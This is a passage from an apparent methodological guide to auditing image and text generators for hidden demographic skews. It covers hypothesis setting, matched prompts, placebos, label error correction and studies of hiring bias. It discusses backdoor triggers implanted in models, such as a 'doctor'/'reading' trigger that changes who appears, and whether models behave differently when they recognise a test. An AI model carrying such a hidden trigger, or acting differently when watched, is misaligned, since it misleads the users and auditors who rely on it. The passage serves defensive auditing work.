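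Earlier versions have a different weakness, because ordinary updates also change who appears. Gupta and Brown found that men made up 81.0% of people in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 70.1% in the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Among pilots, however, the share of men rose from between 80 and 88% in the older versions to 98%. A change in the overall share is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Comparing the phrase's effect in the two versions is more useful, since a general shift towards women should affect both wordings.

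A reference model raises similar problems. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of image generators, each a slow model and its faster replacement, using prompts that named objects without specifying a colour. After a correction for chance, about 5% to 30% of the pictures would have had to change colour for the two models in a pair to match. Some of the faster models used more warm colours than the originals and others used fewer, although nobody had set out to change the colours. The paper therefore treats the slow model as a baseline for behaviour, without assuming that its choices are fair or correct.

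The best reference is usually the model from which the suspect model was built. Testing several other unaltered models as well would show how much the phrase's effect varies without tampering. If the effect varies by 5 points among them, finding it 5 points larger in the suspect model than in one of them is weak evidence of tampering.

### When percentage points and odds ratios disagree

The two common ways to compare shares are subtracting percentages and calculating an odds ratio. Odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When 25% of engineers are women, the odds are 25 to 75, or one third. An odds ratio divides the odds with the trigger by the odds without it. If the share falls from 30% without the trigger to 25% with it, the odds ratio is about 0.78.

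Percentage-point differences and odds ratios can give very different impressions of the same change when a share is close to 0% or 100%. In Balestri's experiment, replacing "a person" with "someone" raised the share of women by about 36 points in GPT Image 1.5, with an odds ratio of 4.6. In Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, the share rose from 99.0% to 99.5%, which is only half a point but doubles the odds. That doubling could easily be chance, because the number of men fell only from four to two per 400 pictures.

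The choice of measure can also determine whether there is an excess. Suppose "annual report" lowers the share of women from 30% to 25% in the suspect model and from 10% to 8% in the reference model. In percentage points, the trigger effects are −5 and −2, so the excess is −3. The odds ratio is about 0.78 in both models, which implies no excess. Both measures are valid, but they rest on different assumptions about how the phrase would have affected the suspect model without tampering.

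Percentage points are easier to interpret because they translate into numbers of pictures. They are safest when the two models start from similar shares, since a given change in points then means nearly the same change in odds. An auditor can also check whether a finding holds on both scales. The interaction between "doctor" and "reading" does. In the altered model, the odds with both words are about 1.5 times what the separate odds ratios would imply, compared with 0.8 times in the clean model.

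### The full hypothesis for "annual report"

The suspicion that "annual report" reduces the number of women is still too vague to test. A complete version would be:

> The prompt asks for a picture of one engineer and does not specify gender. Replacing "training manual" with "annual report" in the prompt lowers the share of pictures showing a woman by at least 5 percentage points more in the suspect model than in the reference model.

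In symbols, let *S* be the share of women in the suspect model and *R* the share in the reference model:

> excess = [*S*(annual report) − *S*(training manual)] − [*R*(annual report) − *R*(training manual)]

The hypothesis is that the excess is −5 points or lower, and the null hypothesis is that it is zero. If the phrase lowers the share from 30% to 25% in the suspect model and from 30% to 28% in the reference model, the excess is only −3 points.

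"Training manual" comes from a different topic, so the test can also detect a trigger that covers corporate finance in general. Changing the topic may also affect who appears in an untampered model's output, which is another reason to include the reference model. A second comparison, with "yearly accounts", can then show whether the exact phrase matters.

The hypothesis also names one group and one direction. If an auditor instead adds up the differences across all groups, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall, random differences never cancel out. In a simulation by Yin and colleagues with 64 labels per model and no true difference, a raw distance of this kind averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating it as a test result gave a false positive 98% of the time.

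The 5-point figure is the smallest shift worth finding. It should depend on how much harm a shift would do, because a threshold that suits one purpose can be useless for another. Cai and colleagues' detector flags an attribute only if its share exceeds the expected share by more than 60 points. If the clean model's share is used as the expected share, the detector would barely flag the "doctor" and "reading" backdoor, at 62.6 points, and would narrowly miss the "professor" and "cinematic" one, at 59.9. It would never flag the "annual report" skew.

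The auditor must fix this figure before seeing any results, because it determines how many pictures the audit needs and because choosing it later allows almost any verdict. After finding a drop of 2 points, an auditor could report a skew by claiming that 2 points was always enough to matter, or clear the model by claiming that only 10 points would have mattered. The auditor must also fix the control phrase, the reference model and the scale in advance, since trying several options and reporting the best result makes a false positive more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance is about 23%.

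Vohra and Ravikiran show how a fixed threshold works in practice. Their first estimate of racial differences in how models ranked job applicants was too imprecise to be useful. Before collecting more data, they set the smallest penalty of interest at 0.067 rank positions, the largest that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. The new data ruled out a penalty of that size in hiring, where any penalty was at most 0.052 positions. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they left the question open there. If they had chosen the threshold after seeing the results, they could have set it high enough to rule out a penalty of interest in all three settings.

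For "annual report", the confidence interval for the excess would be evidence of a skew if it lay entirely below zero, and would rule out a drop of 5 points or more if it lay entirely above −5. An interval from −4 to −1 would do both, indicating a skew smaller than the auditor set out to find. An interval from −7 to +1 would not be evidence of a skew, but it would not rule out a drop of 5 points or more either.

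## Writing matched prompts and choosing the test format

The hypothesis about "annual report" specifies which phrases the auditor will compare, but not the rest of the prompt. The surrounding words can change who appears as much as the phrase can, so the auditor needs prompts that differ only in that phrase. In an audit of a text model, how the auditor asks for a judgment can also change the result.

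### Sampling realistic contexts

It is better to write perhaps fifty scenes in which an engineer might appear, and to use every phrase in every scene, than to make thousands of pictures from one prompt. A result from one prompt would hold only for that prompt and could overstate the skew, as with the "doctor" and "reading" backdoor.

Scenes that an auditor invents may not resemble what users ask for. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) started from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts people's days into 465 activities. They dropped 114 unsuitable entries and had a language model turn activities from the rest into small decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. A published list of engineers' tasks could serve the same purpose here. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote appeals for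 financial help by hand to keep language models' writing patterns out of the test material, and used 1.29 million real GoFundMe crowdfunding campaigns as a guide to length and content.

The scenes shouldn't hint at the answer. Alexander and colleagues had two researchers guess which characteristic each scenario tested. When both guessed correctly, the pair discussed the scenario, and they dropped 26 of the 40 that reached this stage. They also excluded a scenario about race that contrasted international foods with local products, because it could associate race with foreignness. To check the engineer prompts, researchers could ask readers to guess whether each scene describes a man or a woman.

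The auditor should also settle the scenes before generating any images. Alexander and colleagues were looking for examples of bias, so when a scenario showed none, they rewrote it up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, up to 19% of cases would show a "significant" difference by chance alone, or about 150 of the 804 combinations of activity and characteristic they tested. They kept 506, so most of those differences are probably real, but they point out that this kind of search can't show how common bias is.

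### Four prompts for "annual report"

One scene gives four matched prompts:

| Role | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A photo for the new annual report, showing one engineer inspecting a water pump |
| Control | A photo for the new training manual, showing one engineer inspecting a water pump |
| Same topic | A photo for the new yearly accounts, showing one engineer inspecting a water pump |
| Placebo | A photo for the new training handbook, showing one engineer inspecting a water pump |

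Each phrase is two words long and names an ordinary workplace document in a neutral tone. Using "the new" avoids a switch between "a" and "an". All four prompts go to both the suspect model and the reference model.

Matched prompts can't have exactly the same meaning. An annual report may suggest smart clothes and senior staff, while a training manual may suggest a workshop. Stating what the engineer is doing leaves less room for such associations, and outputs from the untampered reference model show how much effect they have on their own.

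A placebo is a comparison built like the real one but with no meaningful difference between the prompts, such as "training manual" against "training handbook". If this swap changes the share of women by 5 points, a 5-point change with "annual report" is unremarkable. One placebo is too few, because even harmless synonyms can differ a great deal, as Balestri found with "a person" and "someone". Ten or so would show the usual range. The auditor can also run the control prompt twice, as if it were two different prompts. Any difference must come from chance or from a change in the service, so frequent "significant" results would reveal a fault in the procedure.

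Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment on job advertisements shows how prompts can differ in an unintended way. The competitive advertisements had titles such as "Regional Director" and the cooperative ones had titles such as "Patient Care Coordinator", so the job changed along with the wording. When they repeated the test without the titles, women still scored 0.69 points lower with the competitive wording, compared with 0.82 points originally. With the titles alone, they found no significant difference. This suggests that the descriptions caused the gap, although a description of patient care may still reveal the job. Their advertisements for the race test were better matched because both versions had the same title.

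They also ran a version that named no group. The models played job seekers and rated their interest in each job. Exclusionary language lowered that interest by 0.73 points when the prompt left race unspecified, by 0.68 when it described the job seeker as White, and by 1.60 when it described the job seeker as Black. The version without a group shows that the wording put off every kind of applicant, and that interest fell by about 0.87 points more for Black job seekers than for those whose race was unspecified.

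#### Order and random seeds

The auditor should send the four kinds of prompt in random order over the same period. If all the "annual report" pictures came on Monday and all the "training manual" pictures on Tuesday, any change caused by a model update on Monday night would look like a trigger effect.

Some image generators let the user set the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. When all four prompts in a scene use the same seed, their pictures start from the same noise and often have a similar composition. With separate seeds and true shares of one gender at 25% and 30%, the trigger picture and its control would differ in gender in 40% of pairs, mostly by chance. Shared seeds can lower that figure and make a real effect easier to see. They help mainly within one model, since the same seed may have a different effect in another. Some text services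 also accept a seed, and Lukk sent a fixed one wherever possible.

### Names as signals of race and gender

In an audit of a text model that judges applicants, a name signals race only if the reader associates it with the intended race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names. On average, people identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% for names from other groups.

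People also infer things other than race from names. The respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. They thought people with Asian surnames were more likely to be citizens if their first names were English. A gap between White and Hispanic applicants could therefore partly reflect assumptions about who is foreign.

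Social class is a similar problem. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents, which found that Americans associate Black and Hispanic names with less education, lower income and a lower class. Stating the person's education didn't fully solve this, since people still placed Black names in a lower class than White names with the same degree, though the gap was much smaller for graduates of elite private universities. These findings weaken the check by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who used data on the education of real mothers, because employers react to what a name suggests, which may differ from the facts about people who have it.

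Validated name lists reduce these problems. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 other characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these other characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so an auditor who used one name per group might measure associations specific to that name.

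Lukk used their ratings to choose 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. From the names that pointed clearly to one race, Lukk took the five in each group whose perceived competence and diligence were closest to the average. Average perceived competence then differed by only 0.13 points between the racial groups on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran used the same 40 names, and leaving out any one of them changed no main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

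The list doesn't match names on how foreign they seem. Its ratings also came from people, and a model may read a name differently. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't check this, and they note that weak recognition of the names could have shrunk the gaps they measured. Asking the model which group each name suggests, as Gaebler and colleagues did, is a simple precaution.

These problems are less serious when the target is a trigger, because the same names appear with and without it. Whatever a name suggests about class or nationality affects both wordings, so it mostly cancels out of the change in the gap unless the trigger itself acts on class. For example, a phrase like "polished professional style" might lower the scores of applicants who seem working-class, and this would look like an effect on Black applicants.

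The rest of the application must also stay the same. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 18 models could infer ethnicity from the languages on an anonymous résumé and gender from the hobbies. An auditor who varies hobbies to make applications look natural may change the applicants' apparent gender.

### Why audits of the same models disagree

Audits of hiring by language models have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model. Of eight earlier audits that Lukk lists, two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 favoured women when choosing among several candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when assessing one candidate at a time.

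Results differ between studies partly because models change. Gao and colleagues found a gap in favour of White-sounding names only in their oldest model. The studies also use different signals and settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when judging Japanese résumés, even after an instruction to ignore name and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* looked at Singapore and used languages and hobbies instead of names. It found that résumés suggesting Chinese or White men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women.

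Small changes to the prompt can also affect the results. Karvonen and Marks produced racial gaps by adding text from Meta's careers pages. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size, so that language doesn't appear to explain them.

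Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, varied only how the question presented the possible answers and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. They tried 22 combinations on 13 models, with five runs of each. For a typical model and topic, these choices explained 55% to 90% of the variation in bias scores, depending on the score, and differences between repeated runs explained the rest. Format therefore mattered more than chance, but these percentages don't show that its effect was large. Some scores also changed sign, but in the examples listed for one model, the scores with the opposite sign were all within 0.005 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. The format could therefore make a bias appear or disappear, but these examples don't show it producing a strong bias in the opposite direction.

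### FairFund-Bench: rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk proposed that much of the disagreement comes from the task researchers give the model. FairFund-Bench tests this with 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several.

When rating single appeals, the models slightly favoured minorities. They scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When ranking appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 behind, though the confidence interval for Hispanic claimants just included zero. They showed no clear difference for Black claimants. All the differences were tiny, and the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants.

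This doesn't explain the earlier disagreement very well. According to Lukk's own list, all four audits that found bias against women and minorities, and both that found bias in their favour, had models judge one candidate at a time.

The benchmark also compared transparent and disguised tests. In a transparent test, the appeals in a list are identical except for the names, so the purpose is easy to see. In a disguised test, each appeal tells a different story, and the names rotate so that every group has every story equally often. The simplest such rotation uses four lists:

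| List | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| B | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| C | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| D | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Comparing claimants within a single list would be unfair because one story may be sadder than another, but these differences cancel out across all four lists. The order of the stories must also rotate. Balancing the stories is essential because their content had much larger effects than race. For example, claimants whose need came from a stigmatized cause, such as drinking, received $795 more if they were taking steps to deal with it.

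The typical model gave everyone the same amount every time in transparent lists, but only 2% of the time in disguised lists that varied race. The average racial gap was $36 in transparent lists and $121 in disguised ones, compared with an equal share of $2,500. For gender, the gaps were $25 and $102.

The larger figures partly reflect chance, because they average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction. Random differences can be much larger in the disguised lists than under equal division, which leaves almost no room for them. Each racial group appeared 120 times per model in the disguised lists. If awards varied with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, a model that ignored race would still show an average gap of at least $50. The benchmark has no placebo test, which would have measured the gap due to chance directly by rotating names from a single group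 through the same stories.

### An attempt to find the same reversal elsewhere

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each field had 12 applications, and each application appeared under all 40 names. The models rated an application, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it against three others. The 36 planned comparisons covered four groups, three fields and three tasks, and none remained significant after correction.

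The two studies conflict less than this suggests. In hiring, Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher than White applicants, about half of Lukk's figure, and the confidence intervals overlap. When the five models judged Lukk's original appeals, the differences had the same directions as before, although both intervals included zero. Together, the studies are consistent with a very small advantage for minorities in single ratings. The evidence for a penalty in rankings is weaker.

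The models' reasoning setting may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off where they could. When they switched it on for two models, the advantage in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, with wide margins of error. An auditor should use whichever setting the real service uses.

Being listed first gave applicants an estimated advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049. The gap between these estimates could be due to chance, but the position effect was clearly above zero. If the auditor always listed White applicants first, the position effect could be mistaken for racial bias.

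#### Planted controls

A planted control is a skew of known size that the auditor adds to check that the audit can recover it. Vohra and Ravikiran added four to the triage rankings, with sizes in standard deviations:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The estimates were all reasonably close to the planted sizes, but the two smallest were indistinguishable from zero, and the effects in dispute are about that small. The rankings would have revealed a large bias in triage, but they provide little evidence about a very small one.

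An auditor can do something similar for "annual report" without altering any model. The auditor takes two sets of pictures from the control prompt, treats one as if it came from the trigger prompt, and replaces a random sixth of its pictures of women with pictures of men in the same scenes. This lowers the share of women in that set from 30% to 25%, so the analysis should report a drop of about 5 points. The test checks the labelling, the sample size and the calculations, but not whether the prompts would activate a real trigger.

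#### The rewording result that vanished

Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent change of −0.32 points after rewording the instructions, but it came from how they assigned names to applications. In this smaller test they assigned the names in a fixed rotation, so some applications kept receiving Black names and others White names. For example, if four names are dealt in turn to two applications, the first application always gets names 1 and 3, and the second always gets names 2 and 4.

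The applications with Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original instructions they averaged 2.96 points, against 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran reassigned the names so that each application appeared equally often with names from every group, the two rewordings changed the gap by only +0.01 and −0.01.

The same error could occur with pictures. If "annual report" appeared more often in office scenes and "training manual" more often in factory scenes, the auditor could mistake an effect of the scene for an effect of the phrase. Using every phrase in every scene prevents this. If some requests fail, the auditor should check that the remaining prompts are still balanced.

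### Whether models recognise a test

Lukk suggests that models may divide money equally in transparent lists because they detect an audit. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models identified transparent requests as fairness tests every time when given a list of possible answers, and 89% of the time when answering in their own words.

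The list of answers was misleading. When choosing from it, the models labeled 70% of disguised requests as fairness tests, but also 74% of placebo requests, which compared no demographic groups. When answering in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised requests and 5% of the placebos that way. An open question is therefore a better way to check whether a prompt looks like a test.

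The models may have ranked applicants equally because the applications were otherwise identical, not because they detected a fairness test. All five gave equal ranks within every such set, including sets that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, so this was a sensible response. But the models also described those hobby and neighbourhood sets as fairness tests 89% of the time, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

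Other evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all of them, though this bias came from the models' own values and was not demographic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. These results could both be true if a note from the user works like a request for good behaviour and a remark in the model's own reasoning does not.

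In a trigger audit, the main danger is missing a skew. If a model recognizes the test and becomes more careful under both wordings, the trigger effect shrinks and may vanish. Recognition could create a false effect only if one phrase made the prompt look more like a test than the other did. The auditor can check for this by asking the open question about both versions.

### Choosing a format when the target is a trigger

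Image audits involve few choices about test format. The auditor requests one picture at a time, for example of an engineer, and each request looks like any other because the comparison exists only in the auditor's records. Separate requests are safer than asking for four pictures at once, since a service might be designed to vary the people within a set.

With a text model that screens applicants, the suspected trigger usually belongs in the job advertisement or the instructions, where it applies to every candidate. Judging candidates one at a time then requires four kinds of request: each of two groups, with and without the trigger. Separate judgments avoid position effects, and no request reveals that the auditor is comparing groups. In response to Vohra and Ravikiran's open question, the models never described a single application as a fairness test. However, a coarse scale can hide a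 small preference, since both candidates might get the same score, such as 4 out of 5.

Ranking candidates side by side reveals more of these preferences, and it suits a service that produces shortlists. It requires rotating the candidates' positions and setting a rule for ties. Lukk's instructions didn't provide for ties, so a model could treat identical claimants equally only by giving an invalid answer. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, which may be one reason their results differ.

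Finding no effect with a transparent list is weak evidence that a model has no hidden skew. If the model ties identical applications with and without the trigger, the measured effect is zero, even if the trigger would change a close decision between different applicants. A positive result is much easier to interpret. If a model ties identical applicants in a thousand lists without the trigger "annual report", then puts the men first whenever the phrase appears, the auditor hardly needs statistics to identify the skew. Transparent lists are therefore useful as a quick first check for a strong implanted skew.

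Disguised lists are better for finding a weak skew or showing that any skew must be small. They need more requests because differences between the applications add noise, and they need placebo lists to show how large a gap that noise can produce.

The trigger may also work in only one kind of request. Whoever implanted it may have used yes-or-no decisions in training, for example, and the accidental gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared in some answer formats but not others. The main test should therefore copy the format of the real service, and the auditor should choose that format before seeing any results. A second format can then show whether the skew extends beyond the first. If "annual report" lowers women's chances in yes-or-no decisions but not in rankings, a service that only ranks applicants may be unaffected.

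## Labelling the people who appear in the outputs

After a generator has produced outputs for the matched prompts, a labeller (a person or a program) has to record who appears in each one. Unlike a real applicant, a generated engineer has no race or gender that a researcher could ask about, because no such person exists. The labels can only describe how viewers would perceive the figure, so "25% women" means that 25% of the pictures show someone who looks like a woman.

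This affects what counts as a labelling mistake. Some auditors compare the labels with what people see in the same pictures. Others generate pictures from prompts that name a group, such as "a Black woman", and treat the prompt as the correct label. The second method takes less work, but the pictures may not match the prompt. They may also show more typical members of the group than the generator would produce if the prompt left gender and race open, so a labeller may do better on these test pictures than in the audit itself.

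### Labelling pictures

Earlier audits used human raters, trained classifiers and programs that answer questions about pictures, according to *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Human raters come closest to measuring perception directly, but they don't always agree, especially about race, so no program can match all of them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 648 pictures from a collection that developers use to train image models. Their agreement on race had a kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team's own classifier agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.638.

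Some racial categories are much harder to identify from a face than others. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, asked 19 people to label faces. The labellers identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The team merged these three groups into one category, which made the labels more reliable. However, the merged category would hide a skew that replaced Indian people with Latino people.

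Face classifiers such as FairFace and DeepFace assign a gender, a race and an age to each face they detect. They are fast and consistent, but they need a visible face and offer only fixed categories, usually with two genders. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, can answer almost any question about the whole figure. Naseh and colleagues asked one such model, LLaVA, yes-or-no questions such as "Is the person female?" A program given the whole figure may also base its labels on the person's surroundings. The classifier built by Girrbach and colleagues sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

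Skin-tone scales avoid racial categories by measuring colour. The Monk scale has ten shades, and the Fitzpatrick scale has six types that were originally meant to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Software can match the skin in a picture to the nearest shade, but lighting, camera settings and background can shift the result by more than one step on the Monk scale. Skin tone also isn't a substitute for race, since people of the same race vary widely in colour.

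### Labelling people in text

An auditor has to label people when a text model invents them, for example in a story about an engineer. This isn't necessary when the model scores job applicants, because the auditor already knows each applicant's intended group. An explicit description such as "a young woman" is the clearest evidence. Pronouns are nearly as clear, but the labeller has to connect them to the right person. In "the engineer met the director in her office", "her" could refer to either person. Names are weaker evidence, particularly of race. People in the survey by Crabtree and colleagues often misjudged race from names.

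Many texts don't indicate gender, so the labeller needs a "not stated" category. The auditor should compare how many texts fall into it under each wording, because a trigger might make the model mention women's gender less often without changing anything else.

A second language model can act as a judge, reading each story for clues that a pronoun count would miss. Its mistakes can distort the result, just as a face classifier's can. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) simulated studies with 5,000 automatic labels and 200 manual ones, varying the labelling program's accuracy from 60% to 95%. More accurate programs caused less bias and made the corrected estimates more precise, so a good labeller is important even when errors will be corrected afterward.

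### Unclear cases and several people

Some figures have no clear gender. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three people labelled pictures of groups of workers and had trouble with figures who wore surgical masks or space helmets, or who were seen from behind in protective gear. Engineers in hard hats could cause the same problem.

Many audits discard such pictures. *BiasIG* (2026) describes a benchmark whose vision-language model tries again when it answers "unknown", and drops the picture if it keeps failing. Wei and colleagues replaced every picture in which their software found no face. They did this most often for prompts about fear, because several generators drew people covering their faces with their hands. If a generator drew frightened women this way more often than frightened men, replacing the pictures would lower the measured share of women.

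It is safer to keep "unclear" as a category and work out how much it could matter. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 pictures with each phrase:

| Phrase | Women | Men | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Annual report" | 240 | 700 | 60 |
| "Training manual" | 290 | 690 | 20 |

If all the unclear figures are men, the share of women falls by 5 points. If the 60 unclear figures are women and the 20 are men, it rises by 1 point. If the 60 are men and the 20 are women, it falls by 7 points. The auditor should report this range, and could narrow it by asking more people to look at the 80 unclear pictures.

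Auditors need to decide in advance how to label pictures with several people. The "annual report" prompt asks for one engineer, so the labeller should record the person inspecting the pump and note separately whether anyone else appears. Some audits label only the largest face, which is simple but could select a colleague in the foreground. Girrbach and colleagues labelled each person and called a picture "mixed" if it showed at least one man and one woman. They left out figures less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels matched human ones less than 90% of the time below that size.

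If the prompt asks for a group of people, the auditor can calculate the share of women in each picture and average those shares across pictures. Counting each person as a separate result would overstate the amount of evidence, because generators tend to draw similar people within a picture.

### How often labellers are wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe a labeller's errors. When the auditor is counting women, sensitivity is the share of women the labeller records as women, and specificity is the share of men it records as men.

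Naseh and colleagues checked LLaVA against human labels on 500 pictures from their altered "doctor" and "reading" model. LLaVA's labels matched the human ones on 97.6%. The human labels recorded a dark-skinned person in 89.0% of the pictures and LLaVA's in 87.4%, so LLaVA missed 10 of the 445 dark-skinned people and wrongly reported one in 2 of the other 55 pictures. Its sensitivity was therefore 97.8% and its specificity 96.4%. The specificity is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 88% to 99%, because it rests on only 55 pictures.

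In a similar check for top hats, LLaVA and the human labels disagreed on 48 of the 500 pictures but gave the same overall rate, 73.4%, because the errors in each direction happened to cancel out. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that a labeller is accurate. Naseh and colleagues report no such check for gender, which they also measured with LLaVA.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) tested three programs on 1,832 generated faces whose race and gender the prompt had specified. FairFace was right about gender 99.7% of the time and about race 95.7% of the time. The corresponding figures were 99.9% and 95.3% for CLIP, a general model that matches pictures with text, and 92.7% and 87.7% for DeepFace.

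Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. For Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew men and women of three races, with and without a descriptive word such as "happy" or "unhappy". The team cropped each picture to the face and measured how often three classifiers recognised the gender in the prompt:

| Classifier | Men, no descriptive word | Women, no descriptive word | Black women, no descriptive word | "Unhappy" women |
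|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 100% | 99.8% | 95.5% or more | 88.7% or more |
| InsightFace | 89.8% | 83.0% | 58.5% | 12.3% |
| DeepFace | 100% | 76.5% | 58.5% | 9.7% |

DeepFace labelled about nine in ten "unhappy" women as men. FairFace recognised most of the same women, so male-looking faces can't be the main explanation. Some of the faces may still have looked male, since the correct label came from the prompt.

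Even a small human check can rule out a large labelling error. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace to label their pictures of workers, and 76.4% appeared to show men. They argue that only an implausibly large error could explain this result. Yet Doh and colleagues found an error of that size with an older generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where DeepFace recognised only 51.1% of women. At that error rate, a set of pictures with 46% women would appear to be 76% men. However, one of Gupta and Brown reviewed 50 of their pictures and disagreed with DeepFace on only 2, whereas that error rate would have produced about 11 disagreements. The finding that men predominate therefore holds up. The check is much too small to support a claim about a few percentage points, since the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%.

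### The audit of Gemini and GPT Image

Balestri's February 2026 audit used four neutral prompts, such as "a person". Its results depend heavily on the labeller. DeepFace labelled the largest face in each of the 3,200 pictures, and Balestri reports no human check of its labels.

| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Labelled as White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
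| Average estimated age | 26.5 | 31.7 |
| Average Monk shade for "a person" (10 is darkest) | 5.1 | 3.5 |

GPT Image and Gemini clearly had opposite gender defaults, because no plausible labelling error could produce a gap of 64 points. The exact shares are less certain. If DeepFace missed the same proportion of women here as in the neutral pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the true share of women in GPT Image's pictures would be about 38% rather than the measured 29.4%. The same correction would give Gemini an impossible share of 122%, so DeepFace must have recognised Gemini's women much more reliably. Auditors therefore can't assume that error rates measured on one generator apply to another.

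The racial labels also need caution. DeepFace labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black, 42 people as Latino and 23 as Middle Eastern. Counts this small could be mostly mistakes. The finding that the overwhelming majority were White is more secure, though the labels reveal little about skin colour. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into Fitzpatrick types III and IV, the middle of the scale, compared with about 6% of GPT Image's.

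Balestri adjusted the colours for lighting, using the background as a reference, but couldn't remove the effect of makeup. Women's skin measured darker than men's, perhaps partly because the generators often gave women blush and warm-toned makeup. A phrase like "annual report" could therefore change the measured skin tone without changing who appears, if it led to more formal makeup.

### Correcting for known error

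If the auditor knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity, a simple formula can recover the true share. The labeller's count of women includes the women it recognises and the men it mislabels:

> observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way:

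> true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labelling method correctly identifies 95% of women (its sensitivity) and 97% of men (its specificity). If the true share of women is 30%, the measured share is 30.6%, and if the true share is 25%, the measured share is 26.0%. Both measurements are close to the truth because the missed women and the mislabelled men nearly cancel out. But the measured difference between the two shares is 4.6 points instead of 5. Any true shift shrinks to 92% of its size, because 0.95 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.92. Detecting the smaller shift takes about 18% more pictures, since the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, and 1/0.92² ≈ 1.18.

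Labelling errors that occur at the same rate for both wordings make a skew look smaller and can't create one. If the error rates from the check by Naseh and colleagues held for all their "doctor" and "reading" pictures, correcting for them would raise the excess trigger effect from 62.2 points to about 66.

The correction can fail when the error rates come from too few checks. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case where specificity was estimated from only three examples and three of four corrected shares fell below zero. If LLaVA's specificity were 88%, the low end of its interval, the clean model's 7.3% rate of dark-skinned people for prompts with neither trigger word would also become negative after correction.

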